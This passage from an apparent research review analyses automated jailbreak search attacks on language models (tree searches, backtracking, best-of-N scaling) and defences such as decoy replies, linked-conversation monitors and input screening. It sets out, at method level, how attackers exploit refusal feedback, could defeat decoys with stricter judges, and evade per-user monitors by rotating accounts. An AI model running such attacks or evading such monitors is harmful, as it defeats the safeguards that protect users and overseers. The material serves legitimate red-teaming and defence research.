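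Judging errors may also explain some of the gain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the search judge and the main final judge. When Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the HarmBench results instead, CKA-Agent's success rates fell from 96–98% to 87–93%, a drop about as large as the whole gain from the second iteration. A third judge, GPT-5 mini, gave rates of 93–98%, so the attack's high success does not depend on one lenient judge.

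A more basic problem is that the attacker model writes the final answer and can produce much of its content unaided. Without access to the target, it fully answered 98 of the 126 HarmBench requests (78%). CKA-Agent succeeded on 121 to 123, depending on the target. The target's replies were therefore needed for only 26 or 27 successes per target, about a fifth of the set. The other successes show little about the target's defences.

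Wei and colleagues also tried using a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the final answer. It succeeded on 38% of the requests alone and on 78% when given the record of the conversation. So the conversations contained useful information, though some of it may have come from the stronger attacker model, which still wrote the questions.

The test of search depth has a similar limitation. On StrongREJECT, with GPT-OSS 120B as the target, raising the maximum depth from 3 to 5 increased full success from 93.9% to 98.2%, and raising it to 7 gave 98.8%. The last increase is about one more success out of 162 requests. A deeper tree has more points to return to, but it also allows longer conversations and more target calls in every iteration, so the improvement may not come from backtracking.

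Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, because MT-JailBench compares conversational attacks under the same limits on turns, retries and target calls. One of its five interchangeable parts, flow control, determines whether an attack continues, retries the current turn, returns to an earlier one or stops. Once budgets and judges were equal, the way an attack wrote its prompts explained most of the variation in success, and flow control gave moderate gains. Some attacks lost much of their advantage when their budgets were restricted. With a good prompt writer and good flow control, sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as generating varied strategies. These results suggest that going back helps, but less than writing better prompts. They don't isolate the effect of going back, because flow control also covers retrying and stopping.

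### What the target remembers

The main version of CKA-Agent sends each question to the target in a new session, so the target has no history to check and the tree exists only in the attacker's records. Wei and colleagues also ran a variant that sent the full history of the current branch with every question. The success rate against GPT-OSS 120B fell from 97.6% to 78.6% on HarmBench and from 98.2% to 84.6% on StrongREJECT. Against the other three targets, it fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

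They describe this variant as giving the model "perfect memory", but the history covers only one branch. When the search goes back, the history no longer includes the questions and refusals from the abandoned branch, as in Crescendo. A defence that kept all the branches together would have more evidence, but this experiment does not show how much that would help.

### Other ways to build the tree

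RedTreez, built for a competition on attacking coding assistants, keeps one tree across many conversations and requests (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025, *RedTWIZ*). DialTree uses a tree to train an attacker model (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025, *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*). *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Aligned LLMs via Lexical Anchor Tree Search* (Kulshreshtha, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs no attacker model and compares it with Tempest, an earlier tree search.

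| Attack | What a node stores | What the search scores | Can it return to a branch it left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA-Agent, Wei and colleagues | A question, the reply and the path to them | Each question with its reply | Yes, from any open leaf |
| MUSE, Yan and colleagues | The conversation so far | Success or failure of each conversation, averaged along its path | Yes, because every trial starts at the root |
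| RedTreez, Horal and colleagues | The attacker's tactics, or the type of reply | Share of conversations through the node that succeeded | Yes, and deleted branches can grow again |
| DialTree, Guo and colleagues | The request, the conversation and the attacker's reasoning | Success or failure of each conversation | No |
| Lexical anchor tree search, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | The conversation and a pool of candidate texts | A yes-or-no verdict on each candidate | Yes, but only in a fixed order |
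| Tempest, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe it | A conversation | Partial compliance by the target | No, if it is an ordinary beam search |

RedTreez tries a different route only when it starts the next conversation, rather than rewinding the current one. Every conversation runs for five turns, even if the target gives a forbidden answer earlier. The nodes store only labels for the target's replies, such as "refusing" or "complying" and "code" or "no code", not their wording, so experience with one request can guide the attack on another. A success raises the success rate of every node on its path, and the program deletes branches whose rate falls below a threshold. While it is still exploring, the program adds a new branch for a type of reply that appears again.

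This tree stores experience that the attacker gathers before the measured attack begins. Horal and colleagues built theirs in conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With DeepSeek V3 as the attacker model, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 91% against Llama 3 70B, which was not used to build the tree.

DialTree moves the search even further from the measured attack, into the attacker model's training. The attacker writes four alternative messages at each turn of a conversation with a small Llama model. The program drops malformed or off-topic messages. If too many branches remain, it chooses which to keep at random instead of by score. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful choices more likely.

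At test time, Guo and colleagues run the trained attacker without tree search, so it cannot return to an earlier branch. It holds one conversation of up to five turns, and succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across twelve targets. They call this figure ASR@1 because they count a conversation as one attempt, but each conversation can take up to five calls to the target.

In a smaller experiment with three targets, training DialTree with the tree gave a success rate 9.8 percentage points higher, on average, than training on separate conversations with the same checks for format and topic. Removing those checks while keeping the tree lowered success by about 25 points. The comparison with separate conversations is fairly direct evidence that branching helps an attacker learn, but it doesn't show whether backtracking helps, because DialTree never resumes a dropped branch.

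Lexical anchor tree search keeps its nodes in a queue and works through them level by level. When a node fails, the program adds up to eight children to the end of the queue. It doesn't update any scores after a failure or move promising branches forward. The advantage is that the first successful conversation it finds is also one of the shortest that would have worked.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report an average of 6.4 queries per successful attack, compared with the 40 to 50 reported for Tempest. With their settings, a failed root uses about twelve queries, four to test its candidates and eight to create its children. An average of 6.4 therefore means that at least half of the successful searches ended before the program finished testing a second node. The method is efficient mainly because it starts from a good point, and the order in which it visits the rest of the tree could have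 mattered only for the harder requests.

Wei and colleagues compared CKA-Agent with one other conversational tree search, DAMON. They describe DAMON as exploring states of the dialogue on the attacker's side, or strategies fixed in advance, and revising its questions after a refusal. Their description doesn't cover what DAMON scores or whether it returns to abandoned branches. On StrongREJECT, with GPT-OSS 120B as the target and the same model writing the final answers, DAMON succeeded on 65.4% of requests and CKA-Agent on 98.2%. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to how CKA-Agent uses the target's replies to choose its next questions. This is plausible, but the two attacks differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it.

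## What does the search learn from each reply, and can a defence distort it?

A black-box search learns about the target only from the delivered response. In attacks such as PAIR and TAP, both the search judge and the attacker model receive that response, so a reply that gives the judge no useful information can still help the attacker model.

### What different replies reveal

Suppose a search has sent one prompt from each of three branches and none has succeeded. The table shows what the search could learn from four kinds of reply, using invented scores from 1 to 10.

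| Delivered response | Scores of the three branches | What the attacker model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The same short refusal each time | 1, 1, 1 | The prompts failed |
| Refusals that give reasons | 1, 1, 1 | What the target objected to in each prompt |
| Partial answers | 2, 4, 7 | Which approach got furthest, and what is still missing |
| A filter's stock refusal | 1, 1, 1 | The prompts failed, even if the model wrote a full answer behind the filter |

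When every branch gets the same refusal, the replies don't show which branch is more promising, so the search has to choose arbitrarily or judge the prompts themselves. A filter can produce identical refusals even when one branch came very close, and so may slow a search without stopping it. The missing feedback may partly explain why Llama Guard tripled TAP's calls against GPT-4o, but the filter may also just have blocked the first successes.

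Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help attackers improve their prompts. They ran PAIR against a filter that screens incoming prompts and followed 100 attacks. The cumulative success rate was 12% after the first step, 36% after the third, 80% after the fourth and 100% after the fifth. This is weak evidence for their claim. They label the sample as successful attacks, so it appears to leave out failed ones, which would make the final 100% inevitable. Repeating the test with the same number of tries but the refusals hidden from the attacker would show how much of the rise came from feedback rather than from repeated tries.

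Even a refusal alone can help an attacker who works on many requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a forbidden task into requests that each look acceptable. One attacker learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked its requests, and reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach. The first attacker learned on one group of tasks and applied what it learned to others. Within a single TAP search, however, a run of identical refusals gives the attacker little basis for choosing which branch to try next, and there may be no clear sign of progress until an attempt succeeds and the search ends.

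### Replies that imitate success

A misleading reply can harm a search more than an uninformative one. For RedTreez, Horal and colleagues chose a judge that missed 25% of malicious code instead of one that missed 6%, because the first raised fewer false alarms, and false alarms would have misdirected the attack's planning.

Zhao and colleagues built a defence, ProAct, that causes such false alarms on purpose. It replaces refusals with decoys, which are harmless replies that look like successful jailbreaks, so that the search judge reports a success and the search stops. ProAct works in three steps:

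1. A model checks whether the target refused. If the target answered, the user receives that answer unchanged.
2. After a refusal, a second model writes a decoy. It works from a short summary of the request and does not see the request itself, which lowers the risk that it writes something harmful.
3. A third model, the surrogate evaluator, judges whether the decoy would pass as a real jailbreak. If not, it explains why and the second model tries again, until a decoy passes or the attempts run out.

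Many decoys contain a string of symbols that supposedly encodes the forbidden instructions but is meaningless. In symbols, let *J*(*r*) = 1 if the search judge accepts reply *r*, and *H*(*r*) = 1 if the reply really is harmful. ProAct looks for replies that maximise the expected value of

$$J(r)\,\bigl(1 - H(r)\bigr),$$

which is 1 only when the judge accepts a harmless reply.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six targets, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5 mini, with four sets of requests. They used PAIR, TAP and two stronger attacks, DAGR and X-Teaming. DAGR, like TAP, sends each prompt in a new chat. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and hold whole conversations. The table averages their published success rates over the 24 combinations of target and request set.

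| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| DAGR | 78.2% | 20.9% |
| X-Teaming | 85.0% | 42.2% |

The largest single drop in attack success was from 94% to 0%, for TAP against Qwen2.5 7B. ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate much less, probably because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and a conversation that builds up gradually may never trigger one. The results also varied with the choice of requests. Against the protected GPT-OSS 20B, X-Teaming succeeded 11% of the time on a sample of 100 AIR-Bench requests and 29.7% of the time on the full set of 3,817.

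ProAct can also act when a separate filter detects an attack. It may then need only one detection to end the search, whereas a filter on its own has to catch every dangerous turn. When ProAct was combined with a filter on the target's outputs, X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4.1 mini fell to 2% or less on all four request sets, but DAGR still succeeded on 30% to 41% of requests.

These figures do not show how the attacks would do if they used their whole budget, because a search that accepts a decoy after two calls leaves the rest unused. An attacker can read the decoy, see that it is useless and start again, but the experiments end at the false success. A 0% success rate after two calls is therefore much weaker evidence for a defence than 0% after 90.

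### Would a better judge see through the decoys?

An attacker could counter the decoys with a better judge, and Zhao and colleagues tested part of this. They gave 100 decoys to two judges that score replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 mini's scores averaged 4.80, and those of the stronger GPT-5 averaged 4.52. Since the scores are whole numbers, GPT-5 must have scored between 12 and 48 of the decoys below 5. A search that stops only at a score of 5 would have continued past those.

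It would soon meet another decoy, however. If each decoy fools the judge with probability *f*, independently of the others, the search gets past *k* decoys with probability

$$(1-f)^k.$$

At the most favourable figure for GPT-5, *f* = 0.52, the search has only about a 3% chance of getting past five decoys. For an even chance of getting past 20, *f* would have to be about 0.034, so a somewhat better judge would not be enough.

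An attacker who knew about ProAct might get *f* that low. The judge could reject any answer it cannot read, which would rule out the most common decoys, or a second judge could check each apparent success before the search stops. Neither change would require extra calls to the target. Zhao and colleagues did not run the most important test of ProAct, a live attack with a judge that is independent or designed to spot decoys.

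In ProAct's main experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was both the attack's judge and the defence's surrogate evaluator, so the defence could test its replies against the same model it had to fool. This may not have helped much, since the attacks' success rate changed only from 20% to 17% when smaller and larger models served as the surrogate evaluator.

The decoys may also mislead honest users. Someone whose legitimate request the target wrongly refuses would receive a convincing fake answer, which is worse than a refusal. ProAct did not change the targets' scores on a test of following instructions, but the harmless instructions in such a test rarely trigger refusals.

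Two related defences use decoys to keep the attacker talking. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that gives vague or evasive replies to waste the attacker's time. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) adds harmless bait and follow-up questions that encourage an attacker to reveal what they want. These defences give a search false signs of progress, so it may make more calls than it would against plain refusals. ProAct makes the search stop after fewer calls, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that a target is easy to break.

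Research on image classifiers suggests that attackers can adapt to distorted feedback. Some attacks make small changes to an image and follow the classifier's confidence scores towards a wrong label. A defence called AAA alters those scores to send the attack in the wrong direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, made the attack switch between seeking lower and higher scores whenever it stopped making progress, which cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. AAA also doesn't stop attacks that use only the label, because it leaves the label unchanged. A jailbreak search has no such label and needs a judge to determine whether it has succeeded, which is why decoys can work.

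### Linking the branches

A tree search also gives information to the defender. One TAP search can send hundreds of prompts that all ask for the same thing. A defender might dismiss any one of them as an odd question, but a few dozen together form a clear pattern.

Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that see one turn, one whole conversation or several linked conversations, and a branching search requires the last kind. The monitor must assess the conversations together and record how the branches are related, including which ones share feedback. Li and colleagues suggest updating the risk estimate as each linked turn arrives, so that the monitor can step in before the search finishes.

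Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests with similar meanings, even when they come from different accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). It gives each request a suspicion score and compares requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

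The monitor was designed to detect cyberattacks split across many accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks when six testers attacked it for two months using 1,159 user IDs. The testers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even after switching IDs. The monitor flagged more requests as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas extra activity within one conversation soon stopped making a difference. A tree search also produces many variants of one request, so it should create a pattern similar to that of the human testers.

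Linking by meaning has limits. The testers found that different wording could spread an attack across neighbouring groups and delay detection, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several groups at once. Large amounts of harmless traffic also make detection harder. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the divided attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With 100 to one, it caught 65.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor that checks one conversation at a time. That rate is one false alarm per 68 harmless conversations, which is a lot for a service with millions of users.

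Prompts are much easier to link when they all come from one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that tracks each user, and notes that an attacker could evade it by rotating accounts. The rotation may look unusual, and stronger identity or payment checks would make disposable accounts harder to get.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies against tasks divided among accounts that the provider could not connect. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. If honest users ask for the same things from new accounts, even an ideal monitor cannot identify which answers someone will later combine.

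TAP should be easier to detect than these divided tasks. Its prompts are all attempts to get the same forbidden answer, so their content is evidence of an attack no matter which accounts send them. CKA-Agent is closer to the divided tasks because it asks narrower questions that may each look harmless.

### Giving the attacker extra feedback

Some evaluators show the attacker more than a real attacker would see. Brown and colleagues, for example, let their testers see the monitor's suspicion scores and how it grouped the testers' requests. The aim is to find out whether the defence is strong or only looks strong because the attacker had little information to learn from.

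*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) tests defences against prompt injection and presents its own, also called PIPES, which screens the outside information that an AI agent receives. It removes any piece that is not the kind of information its source should provide. For example, a restaurant can describe its own food but cannot set its own customer rating.

The attack was a version of PAIR with up to ten attempts. After each failure, the attacker model was given the agent's reasoning and actions, and the defence's reasoning, verdicts and what it had removed. Against Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the attack's average success rate fell from 84.7% without a defence to 2.3% with PIPES. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 21.6% to 1.1%.

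The result for Gemma was four successes in 195 searches. A weak attack cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the same procedure did better against other defences. On the three sets of tasks based on the VitaBench benchmark, it succeeded 19.1% of the time against PromptArmor and 17.9% against DRIFT, compared with 2.8% against PIPES.

A low success rate is more reassuring when the attacker had this much extra feedback. A high rate would have shown that PIPES can fail, but it would probably have overstated how often an ordinary attacker could break it in ten attempts. The test was still not a worst case. Kariyappa and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B as the attacker model, and a stronger model or a larger budget might have exposed more weaknesses.

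Their main results do not include the same attack without the extra feedback, so they cannot show how much the feedback helped. The test of MELON is a more direct comparison. The same attack was more successful with a full description of the defence than without one, although this test varied advance knowledge and not feedback during the search.

Evaluators therefore have to report what the attacker could see as well as how many calls it made. This should include whether the attacker received full replies or only stock refusals, and whether it saw the target's reasoning or the defence's scores and verdicts. Ten calls with the defence's reasoning attached may help the attacker far more than ten that return the same refusal, but none of these studies measured how many ordinary calls the extra feedback replaces.

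## How does success grow with the number of tries?

He et al. measured success at every budget from 1 to 100 target calls per request. They plotted budget curves, which show ASR@*B* against *B*, for eight of their eleven attacks, leaving out three that only send short fixed lists of templates. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up rounds all counted as calls. Seven of the eight attacks use an attacker model, and all seven used the same small one, Qwen2.5 7B. Llama Guard 4 graded the responses, and each attack stopped working on a request after the first response graded as a success.

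The targets ran at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most likely next word. Sending the same prompt twice should then give the same reply, so more tries could help best-of-N only through its random changes to the prompt.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, the ranking of two attacks depended on the budget. After five calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and best-of-N on 43.5%, a lead of 34 requests for TAP. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by only nine requests, with 96.0% against 91.5%. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and they warn against ranking attacks by small gaps at a single budget. Given that warning, it is safer to conclude only that best-of-N caught up with TAP.

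The final success rates differ much more on other targets. The table gives ASR@100 on the same requests, with the average number of target calls in brackets.

| Target | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% (27.4) | 91.5% (16.2) | 79.5% (28.5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% (23.0) | 94.5% (10.9) | 74.5% (32.8) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.0% (37.2) | 58.0% (61.2) | 41.0% (69.5) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.0% (60.9) | 22.5% (85.7) | 30.5% (78.8) |
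| GPT-4o | 54.5% (64.2) | 85.0% (27.5) | 78.5% (29.2) |

TAP's final success rate was far below best-of-N's on the two GPT-OSS models and far above it on GPT-4o, so neither attack is stronger in general.

### What the average number of calls measures

For a request on which the attack succeeds, He and colleagues count the calls up to and including the first success. For a failure they count the whole budget. With *c* as the count for request *i*, and ASR@0 taken as zero, the average is

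$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B) = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the area above the budget curve, so an attack that succeeds early can have a low average even if another attack eventually succeeds on more requests. This happened with TAP and best-of-N on Llama 3.1 8B.

When a search reaches its limit without success, the result is censored, meaning we know only that success would take more calls than the limit. Entering such a search as 100 calls makes the average a lower bound on the number of calls needed for success. It also means these averages can't be compared with those of Mehrotra and colleagues, who counted the calls that failed searches actually made.

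The average number of calls gives a rough idea of when successes arrive. Against GPT-OSS 120B, TAP failed on 77.5% of requests, and at 100 calls each, those failures account for 77.5 of the 85.7 calls in the average. The other 8.2 come from the 22.5% of requests that succeeded, so a successful search took about 36 calls on average. TAP was still finding successes well into its budget, though slowly.

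### How quickly the gains shrink

He and colleagues also ran the attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public test set. These are the average success rates across the five targets.

| Target calls | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
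| 50 | 68.8% | 65.4% | 47.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

PAIR ranked third of the eight attacks at five calls and sixth at 100. Rainbow Teaming, which builds a varied collection of prompts and reuses its strategies, rose in the ranking. The strongest attack, ReNeLLM, reached 92.4% success within ten calls, so further calls could add little.

Each further gain in success rate takes more calls than the last. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP needed 2 calls to succeed on 30% of these requests, 8 to succeed on 60% and 89 to succeed on 90%.

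The gains do not always shrink this steadily. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested an evolutionary search, which stores every prompt it has tried with its score and shows some of the better ones to the attacker model as examples. Each attempt sends one prompt to the target. A judge scores the reply from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer and 5 a detailed one that a novice could follow. The table shows the share of 50 HarmBench requests that reached each of these two scores. The paper labels these results "ASR@4" and "ASR@5", where the numbers are scores, not budgets.

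| Target | Score of 4 or 5, within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5, within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains occur early and that large budgets are often inefficient. That holds for the weaker targets. But on GPT-OSS 120B, the most resistant of the four targets, success at a score of 5 rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100. An evaluation that stopped at 50 attempts would have missed more than a third of the successes found by 100. The curve also depends on the definition of success. After ten attempts on Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate is almost 100% if a score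 of 4 is enough, but about one-third if a 5 is required.

### Independent tries

To explain these shapes, it helps to start with tries that do not affect one another. Suppose that each try on a request succeeds with the same chance *p*, whatever happened before. All *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The failure rate on that one request falls exponentially. At *p* = 2%, 100 tries give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

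The requests in a test set differ in difficulty. The next table shows four invented targets, each with a 2% success rate at one call.

| Target | Chance per try on each request | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% on every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| B | 20% on one request in ten, zero on the others | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 100% on one request in 50, zero on the others | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
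| D | spread smoothly, with many values close to zero | 2% | 13% | 39% | 61% |

A test with one call per request cannot distinguish these targets. Given many calls, an attacker succeeds on almost every request against target A, but against target C succeeds only on the requests that worked on the first call. Even a run of 100 calls cannot fully predict the results of further calls, because a request that failed 100 times may have a success chance of zero or of one in a thousand per call.

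Target A is also the extreme case. For a given success rate at one call, no spread of chances can beat an equal chance on every request, because any spread wastes some tries on requests that had already fallen. Independent tries therefore obey a ceiling:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}K \le 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@1})^K.$$

The success rates of real attacks can diverge just as sharply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of varying a prompt at random, both against Llama 3.1 8B protected by the SAGE defence. With 100 calls per request, one method's success rate rose from 4.7% to 67.0%, while the other's rose by 3 percentage points and stayed close to zero. Since the two were tested under the same conditions, a low success rate for one kind of repeated attack is weak evidence of how another's will grow.

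The formula also applies to judging errors. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer, but the final judge wrongly counts 0.5% of its replies, at random, as successes. After 100 calls per request, the measured success rate would be 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Such errors may cause part of the rise in any budget curve, and that part grows with the budget unless someone checks the apparent successes.

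### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that best-of-N's success rate rose along a regular curve. Under a power law, the failure rate falls in proportion to the number of tries, *K*, raised to a fixed negative exponent, so each doubling of *K* removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. This decline is much slower than the exponential one that independent tries produce on a single request.

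Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. They reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 HarmBench requests, along with data on language models solving mathematics problems. For each request, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries, and the power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

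With a budget of *K* tries, the attack has probably succeeded on requests whose chance of success per try is well above 1/*K* and probably failed on those whose chance is well below it. Raising the budget from 100 tries to 1,000 mostly adds successes on requests with chances between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The shape of the average success curve therefore depends on how many requests there are at each level of difficulty, and at large budgets only the very hard requests still affect it.

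Let *f*(*p*) be the density of requests at chance *p*, and suppose that near zero it behaves like *C p* to the power *b* − 1. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*K* is close to *e* to the power −*Kp*, and the average failure rate becomes

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-Kp}\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,K^{-b}.$$

Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant here. A small *b* means many requests with almost no chance of success, and slow growth. With *b* = 0.2, each doubling of the tries removes about 13% of the remaining failures. With *b* = 1 it removes half. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up near zero. (Their formula uses the negative logarithm of the success rate instead of the failure rate, but the two are nearly equal once success is close to 100%.)

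Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern, with success rising faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within its budget, so this target had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in average success.

The exponent depends as much on the test set as on the target. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may arise partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty. Removing the hardest fifth of the requests would change the curve, even with the same attack and target.

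### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

If the spread of chances determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate the spread from a small test and calculate the rest of the curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SABER.

1. The evaluator makes *n* independent tries on every request and counts the successes on each.
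2. SABER fits a Beta distribution to the chances per try. This is a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The fit uses the counts themselves, so it allows for the fact that a request with no success in 100 tries may still have a small chance.
3. The fitted α takes the place of the exponent *b*, and the success rate measured at *n* tries fixes the starting point.

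The prediction for a larger number of tries *N* is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \;\approx\; 1-\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Target D in the table above has a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8. It fails on 61% of requests at 100 calls. Ten times as many calls multiply the failures by 0.1^0.2, or 0.63, which leaves 39% and gives the 61% success rate in the last column. A larger α means faster growth. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

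Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The mean error was 12.04 points for a simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the independent-tries formula and so predicts that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the measured rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. SABER's largest error, 6 points, was for the same attack and target with the other judge.

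In the same experiments, an attack that generates adversarial endings for prompts started ahead of the random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini but lost its lead by the 15th try. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 75.2%, compared with 92.6% for the random text changes.

Estimating how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate is riskier than predicting the success rate after 1,000 tries. For target D, the formula gives about 860,000 calls for 90% success if α is 0.2, but about 140,000 if α is 0.25. The same change in α moves the predicted success rate at 1,000 calls by only about 4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues tested estimates of the number of tries needed, but only where the answer was close to the data. From 200 tries, they estimated that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 tries in three cases, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

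### Does the exponent stay fixed?

*Escaping Alignment* argues that it does not. The study models a jailbreak as the crossing of a barrier, borrowing from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and occasionally escape. For request *r* and random variation *v* of its prompt, the chance of a harmful reply is

$$p_{r,v}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-A_r-h_{r,v}/T}\right).$$

*A* is a barrier that the request has under every variation, *h* is an additional barrier that depends on the variation, and *T* is the target's sampling temperature. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests, and the study fits them separately for each target.

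For an attack that draws one reply from each new variation, each request has a single effective barrier *E*, and a try succeeds with average probability *e* to the power −*E*. Across requests, *E* roughly follows a bell curve. After *N* tries, the requests that the attack has not yet broken are mostly those with *E* above ln *N*. Every tenfold increase in *N* raises that cut-off by 2.3, and towards the upper end of the bell curve each such step removes a larger share of the remaining requests than the one before.

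If we treat the cut-off as sharp, the fitted values for Qwen2.5 7B (mean 4.40, standard deviation 1.76) imply that attacks would still fail on about 45% of requests after 100 tries, 8% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in tries divides the failures by about 6 and the second by about 25, whereas a fixed exponent would give the same factor both times.

The study tested the trap model on five small open language models, using up to 400 AdvBench requests. For two of them, it fitted the curve on at most 100 variations per request and compared the forecast with a separate run of 10,000. The trap model's predicted failure rate was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta fit that SABER uses. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and did not settle at a constant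 value.

These results are compatible with SABER's good record. On one of the two models, the trap model and the Beta fit were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, and SABER's tests went only from 100 to 1,000. The choice of curve matters for longer forecasts. Most of the trap experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker cannot do, but a test that changed characters in the prompt supported the same structure.

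The Best-of-N results from He and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. Doubling the calls from 5 to 10 removed 15% of the remaining failures, and doubling them from 50 to 100 removed 31%, so the exponent rose. But under a Beta distribution the exponent also starts low and rises to a fixed value, and 100 calls may be too few to show whether it keeps rising.

There is a related dispute about very large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change the slow power law into something much faster. They write the failure rate after *k* samples as

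$$1-\Pi_k \;\sim\; C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}.$$

Without an attack, μ is zero and the failure rate still follows a power law. If the attack is strong enough to give even the hardest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the failure rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of tries. This happened with a small Llama model, but results for a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

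*Escaping Alignment* offers a simpler explanation. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken all the others, the curve for the whole set is just the curve for that one, which is exponential. When the study took random subsets of its requests, the exponential fall began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. That is good evidence about the study's own data, but it does not rule out a real minimum chance in the experiments of Halder and colleagues, who used different attacks. In either case, a curve that rises steeply to 100% on a few hundred requests shows that the attack has broken every request in the test set, and it might still fail on a harder request outside it.

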